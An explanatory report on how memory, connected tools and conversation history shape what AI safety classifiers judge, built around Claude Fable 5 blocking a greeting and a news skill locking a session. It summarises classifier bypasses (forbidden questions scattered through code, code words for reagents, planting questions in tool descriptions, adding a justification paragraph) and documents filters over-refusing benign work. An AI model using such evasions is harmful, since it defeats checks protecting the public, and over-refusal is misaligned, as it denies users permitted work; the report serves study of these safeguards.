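# How persistent memory and connected tools change what safety filters see

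## What a model and its safety filters read besides the user's message

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which produces text, and ordinary software that selects the text the model receives. When a person sends a message, the software adds the company's standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations, descriptions of the outside services the assistant can use, everything said so far, and sometimes documents fetched to help with the answer. The model reads all of this as one long text, and in many products the automatic filters that decide whether the model may answer do the same. Two people can therefore type the same words and one can get an answer while the other gets a refusal, because of text that neither of them typed.

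In this report, the visible message is the text that the user types in the current turn, and the unseen context is everything else the model reads for that turn. The user did not write most of it, or cannot see it.

### How a greeting becomes a request

Requests to a model commonly start with tool definitions, followed by the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company or developer writes for the model) and then the conversation. *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this order for every request in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

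A tool is a function that the model can ask the software to run, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. The model sees a tool description, made up of a name, an explanatory text and a format for the input, but never the program behind the tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool. It also explains that Anthropic's servers combine the tool descriptions and the developer's own instructions into one system prompt. Outsiders write many of these descriptions. A connector links an assistant to an outside service, such as email or a database. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, a program called an MCP server supplies the descriptions of the tools it offers.

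Persistent memory also reaches the model as text. Software saves notes or records from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code keeps a file of notes the model wrote in past sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The earlier turns of the current conversation come next, along with any retrieved context, which means documents, web results or memories that software fetches and adds to the request. The user's message is usually near the end, though the model may fetch more text after reading it.

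The user's message can be a small part of what a model reads. For *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* (2026), a developer typed the prompt `just say "hello", nothing else` into three programming assistants connected to the same model and recorded what each one sent. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Part of the request | Claude Code | OpenCode | pi |
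|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 6,600 | 2,400 | 900 |
| Tool descriptions | 18,900 | 9,700 | 1,100 |
| Typed prompt, with reminders that Claude Code attaches | 1,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Whole request, as recorded | 28,407 | 12,374 | 2,768 |

The parts are estimates from character counts, so they add up to somewhat less than the totals. In Claude Code, the typed words made up about one token in four thousand. Sending "Hello, Claude" to the model without assistant software uses 12 input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

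Much of the added text concerns risky subjects. Claude Code's description of the tool that runs commands on the user's computer is 10,637 characters long, and much of it is rules about destructive commands and files that hold passwords. The description is sent even when the user only asks for a greeting. Every user gets the same rules, so a company can tune its filters to tolerate them. Memories and connectors are harder to allow for because they differ between accounts. The developer had removed all added MCP tools and skills before measuring. In Anthropic's own simulation of a session, which uses illustrative sizes, memory takes up 680 tokens and the user's standing instructions take up 2,120. They are part of 7,850 tokens that load before the user types a 45-token request and do not appear on the user's screen.

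Unseen context also changes during a conversation. *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model* records the traffic of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which sent a 16-character prompt in a request of 42,980 bytes. With two MCP servers connected, Codex left their seven tool descriptions out of the first request. It added them when a step in the task called for them, and the next request grew by about 4,210 tokens. Reading one long log file roughly doubled the request, from 10,418 tokens to 20,350. A filter that checks the third message in such a session may read text that was absent when it checked the second.

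### Why the same text goes out on every turn

The model keeps nothing between calls, so each request has to include any earlier conversation the model is to use. Anthropic's interface for developers is "stateless", meaning that the developer's software sends the full history each time. Anthropic accepts histories that include replies the model never wrote. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a short time so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model's answer still depends on the whole conversation.

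Anthropic describes a small programming fix that took five requests, each containing the entire conversation up to that point. The servers cache the results of computations on text they have already processed and charge a tenth of the normal price for that text, but the content of the conversation stays the same. A web page that the assistant fetched in turn 3 is still there in turn 40, above a message that may be unrelated to it. If that page triggers a filter, it can do so again on every later turn until someone removes the page or starts a new conversation. When a conversation grows too long, some assistants replace the history with a model-written summary, and from then on the filter reads that summary instead of the original text.

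### A notation for the influence of context

If C is the unseen context and m is the visible message, a filter computes f(C, m), which may be a score or a decision, 1 for block and 0 for allow. Comparing f(C, m) with f(nothing, m) shows what C contributes. If a filter blocks "hello" in one person's account but allows it on its own, something in C caused the block, and removing the memories, connectors and earlier turns one at a time will show what it was.

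Real experiments are rarely this clean. A product may not run without its system prompt, so researchers often remove only the memory. This gives a stateless baseline, which is the same model given the same message with no memory. Models also pick their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so a single pair of runs proves little.

A difference between f(C, m) and f(nothing, m) also does not show which verdict is right. Context can cause a false positive, where a filter blocks a harmless request, or a false negative, where it lets through a harmful request or response. A memory full of notes on computer viruses may push the score of an innocent question over the limit. A stored note that the user has permission to attack a certain network may make a harmful request look legitimate. Models do make this mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude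 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Context can also correct an error. A filter that reads only the harmless words "Go on to the next step" will miss that the previous step was part of a recipe for nerve gas.

Companies do not always count false positives the same way. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its filters to block some probably benign requests as a "safety margin", and it calls these blocks false positives. The system card applies the term to "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude harmless requests that fall inside the margin.

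Many false positives can be explained without unseen context. In June 2026, a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This is called a fallback, where a less capable model answers a blocked request. The topic was enough to explain this block, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The topic doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5 also blocked the word "hello" that month.

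### Who judges a request, and on what text

Training teaches the main model to decline some requests. The model reads the whole request, so anything in C can affect whether it declines. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. In the notation above, f(C, m) differed from f(nothing, m).

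A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model, that labels requests or responses as allowed or not. A classifier that is itself a language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is also called a guard model. Several classifiers may run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, which is part of the unseen context, during the conversation.

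A classifier can react only to what is in its scope, meaning the parts of a request or conversation that its developer gives it to judge. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers. If its scope is the whole request, a memory or tool description can affect its verdict like any other text. If its scope is only the visible message, the rest of the request cannot affect the verdict, and the classifier will miss any harm that only the rest of the request reveals.

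An output classifier reads the model's response. Context outside the classifier's input still affects it indirectly, because the model read that context before writing the response. Suppose a memory records that the user breeds snakes, and the model mentions venom in reply to an unrelated question. The classifier's input then includes a word that came from the memory, but not the memory itself. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the conversation that led to it, so context affects it both directly, as part of its input, and indirectly, through the response.

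Probes work inside the main model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small formula, trained on labelled examples, that estimates from those numbers whether the text is harmful. In its simplest form, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set it out, the estimate at token t is

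p(harmful | x₁…xₜ) = σ(W · ψₜ(x₁…xₜ) + b)

Here x₁…xₜ are the tokens so far and ψₜ holds the activations at token t. Training sets W and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The formula uses the activations at a single position, but the model computes those activations from every token up to that position. If 28,000 tokens of unseen context come before "hello", they influence the activations at "hello". A developer can give an external classifier the visible message alone, but would have to run the main model a second time without the context to do the same for a probe.

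A probe scores every token, and the rule for combining those scores determines which error a long context tends to cause. Suppose 5,000 tokens of harmless context score −1 each and the 50 tokens of a harmful message score +4 each. The average is (50 × 4 − 5,000) / 5,050, or about −0.95, so a filter that averages the scores lets the message through. A filter that uses the highest score blocks it, but would also block a harmless message such as "hello" if a single token in a stored document scored +4.

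In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. A design that took a weighted average over the tokens raised false alarms on long contexts. The team replaced the average with the score of the highest-scoring token, which also kept a small harmful passage from being diluted by the text around it. Google used the findings when it put such probes into Gemini.

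### Two stages: Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its predecessor, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on artificial examples that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around this earlier system. In the first, attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to reassemble it. In the second, they had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which looked harmless when the classifier checked only the output.

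An exchange classifier made both tricks harder. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts to break the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new classifier, about half the rate. Two weaknesses are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the two systems protected different models, but the drop is consistent with the design, since the same classifier now reads both the code word and its meaning. The new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old system.

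Anthropic brought the cost down by working in two stages. A probe screens all traffic, which costs almost nothing because the model has computed the activations anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The second stage's verdict therefore depends partly on the probe's score. With invented scores and a blocking threshold of zero, a probe score of +2 outweighs a classifier score of −1, since (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 1) = 0.65. If unseen context has raised the probe's score, that increase carries over into the final verdict. In Google's version, designed by Kramár and colleagues, the probe alone decides the extreme cases. A very low probe score lets the request pass, a very high one blocks it, and only the uncertain cases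 in between go to a language model.

Anthropic ran its system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the system. The low average flag rate is a poor guide to how often individual users are blocked. The software resends the same memories and tool descriptions every turn, so a person whose context triggers the filter once may trigger it repeatedly, while most people never do.

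The design has since spread to other kinds of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic described a nearly identical cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the conversation. In most products, a blocked request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including memory and content from connectors.

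## Claude Fable 5 and the word "hello", June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted partners. Classifiers checked Fable 5's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's output to train a rival. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

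Mike Famulare is principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the central passage of his report, issue 66657 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Famulare wrote that the filter handed his first message to Opus 4.8 in "essentially every session on my account". In one session he had typed only "hello!". He said that the request contained no project files and that the model had not yet read a file or run a tool.

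According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), Famulare filed the issue on launch day after six blocked sessions in a row. He concluded that the filter was scoring the text Claude Code sends with every request: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of his connected MCP servers. One server was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. IHME is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which estimates deaths and illness by cause and country. The dataset contains ordinary public health statistics, but its name includes the kind of word a biology filter learns to react to.

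Hyrax, which sells automated code review, writes that Famulare typed only "hello" in all six sessions, while the passage in Claburn's article mentions one such session. The safer reading is that six sessions fell back at the first turn and at least one of them contained only a greeting.

### What Famulare tested and what he inferred

The greeting is good evidence that the visible message did not cause the block. In the notation of the previous section, Famulare observed f(C, "hello!") = 1, which doesn't show what part of C was responsible. Neither article describes a run with the disease server disconnected, so it is an inference that the server's name triggered the block. The quoted passage doesn't identify which classifier fired, so the biology filter's involvement is also an assumption, though a reasonable one given Famulare's work.

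Other text in the request could have had the same effect. *Model configuration*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, lists some of what Claude Code sends with the first request. This includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the user or a team writes, and the git status, a summary of recent changes to the project's files. Claude Code also sends directory names. An epidemiologist may well have folders named after diseases, and a folder's name can reach the filter even if no file inside it does.

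On the same page, Anthropic confirms that a fallback can happen on a session's first request, "before you send anything unusual", because a repository with security or biology material can trip the classifier by itself. MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a guide from the week of the launch, already describes this warning. Neither Claburn nor Hyrax reports a reply from Anthropic to issue 66657. A spokesperson told Claburn that the company had made its safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives for biological research, but this statement was about the filters in general and neither confirmed nor ruled out Famulare's explanation.

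Anthropic provides a command, `claude --safe-mode`, that helps users narrow down the cause. It starts a session without CLAUDE.md, MCP servers, skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). If a greeting triggers a fallback in a normal session but not in safe mode, one of these is probably the cause, and the user can restore them one at a time to find it. If the greeting still triggers a fallback, the cause may be the git status or directory names, which safe mode leaves in.

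A more direct test of Famulare's idea would be to rename the server and change nothing else. Six sessions under each name would be enough if the effect is as strong as he described. If six of the twelve sessions fell back and the name made no difference, the probability that all six were under the old name would be 1 in 924.

There was little time to run such a test on the launch version, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, after the US government placed export controls on the model. By the time Anthropic restored access on July 1, it had added a new cybersecurity classifier, which it acknowledged would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A user whose greeting triggered a fallback in July therefore faced different filters than Famulare had.

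### Blocks that the typed words can explain

Many users complained that week, but most of the published complaints are weak evidence about unseen context because the typed text already touched a sensitive subject. Claburn lists bug reports about editing the résumé of an application security architect and about software for managing laboratories. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter. Osmani's list of harmless queries that the filter downgraded includes "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal and a statistics calculator for clinical trials. Claburn also lists issue 66587, a report of blocks on "benign messages" whose title doesn't name a subject.

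A larger study shows how much the filter could block with very little added context. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions into Claude's website between June 9 and 12. They started a new chat for each one, kept the default settings and added no system prompt. Fable 5 handed 243 of the questions, or 48.6%, to Opus 4.8 before answering. It stopped partway through answering another 21. The filter caught 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only 5 of 19 about mental health. It caught 21 of the 22 questions containing the word "survive".

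The filter's decisions could also depend on small differences. Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but handed over "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?". Adiniaev and colleagues asked each question once, so the difference may be partly random. If many ordinary questions were that close to the limit, a small contribution from a memory or a server name could have changed the decision on some of them.

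### A test of 120 exam questions

Another test bears more directly on Famulare's explanation because it ran through Claude Code. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It sent each question in a separate run, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

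| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The filter blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. It blocked school biology more often than virology, even though virology is closer to biological weapons, so it was evidently reacting more to the broad topic than to the danger.

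The filter blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, which is the result most relevant to the "hello" case. The philosophy questions were presumably sent with much the same standard Claude Code text as Famulare's greeting. If that text had been enough to trigger a block, the filter would have blocked them too. If the text had triggered a block in 6.4% of requests, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no blocks in 45 questions, so the true rate in this setup was probably lower.

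This counts against one part of Famulare's explanation, that the filter was reacting to Claude Code's system prompt and built-in tools. It makes the parts about things that differ between accounts more likely. The test's write-up mentions no connected MCP servers, while Famulare had several, including one named after a disease dataset. But the two setups may have differed in many other ways, including CLAUDE.md files, directory names and the date of the test. Filters changed quickly that week. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?", which the filter had blocked on June 10, got a normal answer a day or two later. The tester also used version 2.1.161 of Claude Code, while MCP Directory gives 2.1.170 as the minimum for Fable 5, so the system prompt and built-in tools may not have been identical either.

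The test also can't show whether the standard text raised the biology questions' scores without being enough to block a request by itself. To find out, the tester would have had to send the same questions to Fable 5 without Claude Code and compare the results.

### How an average under 5% can mean 100% for one person

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% and Famulare's report of nearly every session can both be right. Suppose a share q of all sessions comes from accounts whose fixed context always triggers the filter, and the other sessions fall back at a rate r. The average is then

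average = q + (1 − q) × r

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, 30 accounts have a context that triggers a fallback in every session. Those 30 accounts produce 600 fallbacks. If the other 970 accounts fall back in 2% of their 19,400 sessions, they add 388, for a total of 988 fallbacks in 20,000 sessions, or 4.9%. The company can truthfully report an average below 5% even though 30 people cannot use the model at all.

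Six blocked sessions in a row are also hard to attribute to chance. If every session had an independent 5% chance of falling back, the chance of six in a row would be 0.05⁶, or 1 in 64 million. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users for Claude as a whole. Even if all of them had tried Fable 5 six times, the expected number with Famulare's experience would be below one. Something that stayed the same across sessions must have caused most of the blocks. It could have been a fixed context or a technical fault affecting his account.

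Blocks can also concentrate on people who ask about particular subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. The 15 computer security questions may have got through because they were exam questions about concepts, while other tests may require working code. None of these rates contradicts Anthropic's average because, as Adiniaev and colleagues point out about their own figure, a rate per question in one field measures something different from a rate per session across all uses.

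A biologist can avoid mentioning biology when asking Fable 5 for help with a tax form. If Famulare's explanation is right, he couldn't have avoided the triggering text that way, because it would have been sent with the tax question too.

### Why Anthropic made the filters so broad

Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In its August account of the decision, Anthropic argues that helpful and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a weapons project as this kind of research. Anthropic judged that one serious failure could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive usually meant that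 a weaker model answered.

Anthropic also had a practical reason for releasing the model with a crude filter and refining it later. Training a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Broad filters also make the safeguards harder to get around. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin of blocked but probably harmless requests than any earlier model. Many evasion tricks work only on requests near the edge of what a filter blocks, and with a wide margin, the answers to those requests are probably harmless.

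Not all critics of the launch objected to this. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert called the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. He objected mainly to separate, hidden restrictions on AI research.

These arguments justify blocking ambiguous questions about biology, but they don't obviously justify blocking a greeting, which a wide margin also makes more likely. As a simplification, suppose the filter adds a score for the context to a score for the message and blocks any total above a limit. A greeting scores about zero, so the outcome depends on the context. If one person's context scores 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, that person's greetings get through. If the company widens the margin by lowering the limit to 0.3, the filter blocks all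 of them, although the context and the messages haven't changed.

Making the filter ignore the fixed part of the request would prevent this, but attackers could exploit it. Users write their own CLAUDE.md files and can run their own MCP servers, so an attacker could put a forbidden question in a tool description and type "hello" to get the model to answer it. A filter that reads the whole request can catch this, but it must be trained to treat the name of a disease database as harmless.

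### The August retraining

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest improvement on everyday health questions, such as understanding symptoms or lab results, and on learning biology. The classifier still blocked Fable 5 from answering requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Opus 5 answered them instead.

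The update may well have fixed Famulare's problem. If the new classifier no longer flags ordinary talk of disease, it is less likely to flag a server named after disease statistics. The update is less likely to help a virologist whose servers and folders are named after viruses, since virology is still on the blocked list.

The 85% figure can't show whether the update helped people whose fixed context triggers fallbacks, because it is another average. If 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update came from what people typed and 100 came from fixed context, retraining that removed 850 of the first group and none of the second would cut the total by 85%, but people with a triggering context would notice no improvement. The announcement doesn't separate the two causes, and it reports no test in which the message was harmless and only the memory, tool names or project files varied.

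In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model configuration* page still warned that workspace context alone could trigger the classifier on the first request of a session, and recommended using safe mode to check. Anthropic's help page about the Fable models tells users that "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". Neither page gives a figure for how often this happens.

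## A news-reading skill that blocked a whole session, August 2026

Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publication O'Reilly Radar, used a skill, or stored set of instructions, in Claude Code to find material for its monthly trends feature. The skill visited about a dozen sites, including The New Stack, The Next Web and Hacker News, and produced a digest of the past day's most important articles. Loukides had run it daily for a couple of months when it stopped with the error "Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged this message." The notice included an invitation to apply to the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic relaxes its filters for people who do security work. O'Reilly Radar (2026) published his account, "When Guardrails Go Wrong", on August 19.

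The skill still ran in a new session with Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and a very similar skill ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Loukides pasted the error into another Claude Code session and asked what had happened. Claude pointed to the skill's descriptions of Hacker News, Bleeping Computer and The Register, and in particular to the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the Hacker News description. Claude had written that description, and Loukides notes that it was also wrong. Claude suggested a more neutral phrase, such as "security industry news", and Loukides made the edit by hand.

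The original session stayed blocked and repeated the error whatever he typed, so he couldn't use it to commit the corrected skill to his GitHub repository. In a new session, Sonnet ran the edited skill correctly.

The block was a false positive by Anthropic's own definition, because reading technology news is neither of the two kinds of activity that Anthropic says its filters block. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists these as work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and work that also has defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

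### How far to trust the model's diagnosis

Claude could read the error message and the skill but not the filter's scores, so its answer was an informed guess about which words looked most suspicious.

The edited skill ran successfully, which gives the guess some support, but Loukides had changed both the wording and the session. He doesn't report running the unedited skill in a new Sonnet session, so the new session alone might have been enough. The skill also fetches different articles every day. One of the sites could have published a detailed report of an attack that triggered the filter, which would explain why the skill failed after months of use. A stricter filter would also explain the failure, and Loukides blames the latest round of safeguards.

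The phrase Claude identified was probably not enough to trigger the filter by itself. Claude must have had the phrase in its context to name it when Loukides asked for the diagnosis. Loukides writes that Sonnet proposed the fixes, and he mentions no block in that session. The phrase may still have been enough together with the rest of the skill or the fetched articles. He could test this by saving one day's articles and running both versions of the skill on them several times, each time in a new Sonnet session.

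### Why the edit did not free the old session

Loukides also asked why the session stayed blocked, and Claude answered that the filter checks the entire conversation. This part of the diagnosis has better support, because Anthropic says in its reference list of Claude Code errors that the usage policy check evaluates the full conversation, so a new message in the same session usually triggers the same refusal. For cybersecurity flags, Anthropic advises users to go back to before the turn that caused the flag.

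When Loukides called the skill, its instructions and anything it fetched became part of the conversation. He corrected the file on his computer, but the conversation still contained the old copy. His request to commit the file included that history. In the earlier notation, m was now harmless, but C still contained the text that had triggered the filter, so f(C, m) was still 1. The new session loaded the corrected file and had no old copy in its history.

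Whether later messages can ever undo a block depends on how the filter combines its scores. Nothing the user adds later changes a probe's scores for earlier tokens, so if the filter uses the highest score, the result after token t is

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

where sₜ is the score of the newest token. This number can rise or stay the same but never fall, so the block lasts as long as the triggering text remains. An average can fall as harmless text dilutes the trigger. Loukides's experience fits the first rule, but it doesn't rule out the second, since a few short prompts would barely change the average of a long conversation.

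### Resetting the context

Loukides's conclusion that the conversation was "forever dead and lost" is too strong, because Claude Code's `/rewind` command returns the session to an earlier checkpoint. Going back to a point before the skill ran would have removed the triggering text and kept the earlier conversation. The user loses the turns after the checkpoint, which may be most of the session if the trigger came early.

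Anthropic recommends `/clear` for users who can't tell which turn caused the block. The command starts a new conversation and keeps the old one on disk. Reopening the old conversation usually brings the block back because the saved transcript still contains the trigger.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives similar advice to developers who build their own software on Claude. They must reset the context after a refusal or expect more refusals. They can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Their software holds the history and sends it with each request, so it can cut out one turn and keep the later ones, which rewinding can't do. Anthropic's sample code uses the simpler option of clearing the whole history.

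The error message recommended a verification program that was a poor fit for someone reading the news. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) currently requires individual applicants to show government photo identification and describe their security work. Anthropic warns that approved users may still see blocks on permitted tasks.

Starting a new session also helps find the cause. If the block disappears, the trigger was probably in the old conversation. If it returns at the first message, as in Famulare's report about "hello", the trigger is more likely something the software loads every time.

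### Reports from firmware and system administration

Months earlier, other users had described blocks that persisted through a session. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker, who works on software exploits, had tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Other security researchers found that Claude Code rejected even simple follow-up messages, and they had to start again. Anthropic blocks exploit development by default, so the first block in such a session may have been intentional. The rejected follow-ups resemble Loukides's case.

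The independent guide *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026) summarizes several reports from Claude Code's public bug tracker that involve more ordinary work. Issue 64405 concerns loading firmware onto circuit boards and setting the permanent security fuses in their chips. Issue 61185 concerns routine system-auditing commands, one of which printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the conversation. Issues 62071 and 63751 describe sessions that stayed blocked even when the user typed only "ok".

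According to the guide, security vocabulary builds up over a session until a harmless sentence such as "flash the remaining boards" triggers the filter. The writer inferred this from user reports and also sells a monthly digest about such problems. The blocklist looks more like a single large trigger. Removing one turn frees a session blocked by a single trigger, but if the vocabulary had built up gradually, the filter would soon block the session again.

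A second guide on the same site, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, warns against blaming vocabulary at all. It reports that in June 2026 the filter blocked ordinary code edits, a status check, and "hi". As with Famulare's greeting, the typed words were harmless, but something in the unseen context could still have triggered the filter.

Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude models, reported similar blocks with Opus 4.7 in April. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user was blocked after typing "hello!" in a project for scheduling work on an assembly line. A reply on Cursor's behalf explained that the filter checks the full chat and the project's code. Another user kept getting blocked after typing "Go ahead." to approve a plan that Opus had proposed. That project involved checking an AI system's analysis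 of surveillance footage. The user got through by adding a paragraph about the purpose of the work.

If the explanation ended the block, then a block can end even though the triggering text is still there. A filter that is a language model could take an explanation into account, but one that keeps the highest score could not. Chance may also have played a part, since the user reports no comparison without the added paragraph. An attacker could write the same kind of paragraph, so a filter that accepts such explanations too readily would be easy to fool.

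According to SC Media, users filed more than 30 reports of blocks on apparently harmless content in April 2026. Loukides's experience was therefore not unique, but the reports can't be used to estimate how often such blocks happen, because most users never file a report and the number of sessions is unknown.

### For and against judging whole conversations

Loukides accepts that there is a reason to judge several messages together. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) is more likely to reach a harmful result through a series of innocent-looking steps than through one openly harmful prompt. Someone might ask for a program that lists the computers on a network, then for one that tries passwords, and then for a way to run the second on the output of the first. Each request could come from an administrator testing their own systems, so a filter needs the whole sequence, and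 whatever the user has revealed about the network, to tell what the finished program is for.

Keeping a block in place after it fires also prevents an attack in which someone could follow a blocked request with "continue" and have the model answer it from its history. Rewinding prevents this too, because it removes the blocked text from the model's input as well as the filter's.

The cost is that one mistake can make a whole session unusable. Suppose each turn adds text that has a probability p of wrongly triggering the filter, and that every later turn is then blocked too. Over n turns, the expected number of blocked turns is

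Σ (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ), summed from t = 1 to n

With p = 0.1% and n = 200, about 18% of sessions hit a false positive, and the expected loss is about 19 turns per session. If each mistake blocked only its own turn, the expected loss would be 0.2 turns. The numbers are invented and assume that errors are independent and that the user never rewinds, but they show how a filter with a low error rate per turn can seriously disrupt long sessions, which also have the most work to lose. Loukides asks whether losing all the context of an innocent project is a reasonable penalty.

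Loukides explains the wider problem using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many harmful items a classifier catches and how many harmless ones it blocks at each threshold. A classifier can be certain of catching everything harmful only if it rejects everything. He concludes that errors are unavoidable but that Anthropic has struck too strict a balance. He also objects that users can't know the limits in advance and that they can change overnight.

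The ROC curve describes how often the filter makes mistakes, but it doesn't determine how much harm each one does. Without changing the threshold, Anthropic could reduce that harm by identifying the text that triggered the block and offering to remove only that part. This would weaken security, since an attacker could use the same information to learn which words to avoid.

Becker objects that serious attackers run models on their own hardware and would not send a valuable exploit to Anthropic. This is an argument against the cybersecurity filter as a whole. If he is right, the filter mainly blocks defenders, whether it reads one message or the entire conversation.

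### Sticky routing

A fallback makes a mistake less disruptive because a weaker model can continue the conversation. The error Loukides saw comes from models without automatic fallback, so his session stopped. For models that have it, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes sticky routing, which handles the later turns.

Once a developer's request has fallen back to another model, Anthropic's servers record which model answered. If later requests in the same conversation also allow a fallback, the servers send them straight to that model. The record lasts for about an hour and applies only within the developer's organization. Anthropic's reason is that the original model would predictably decline every turn, so trying it again would only add to the bill.

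The servers identify the conversation by a hash of its earlier text, a short code computed from the text that lets them recognize the conversation without storing its content. Changing the text changes the hash, so a developer who removes the triggering turn should get the original model back before the hour is up, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. If the text stays, the first request after the hour goes to the original model again and will probably be declined.

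With sticky routing, a single trigger can cause a series of fallbacks. If a document triggers the filter at turn 5 and the weaker model answers turns 6 to 20, those fifteen answers don't show that the filter flagged each of the user's messages, because the original model never received them. Anthropic calls the routing "best-effort" and tells developers that the original model may be tried again at any time, so a conversation can also return to it.

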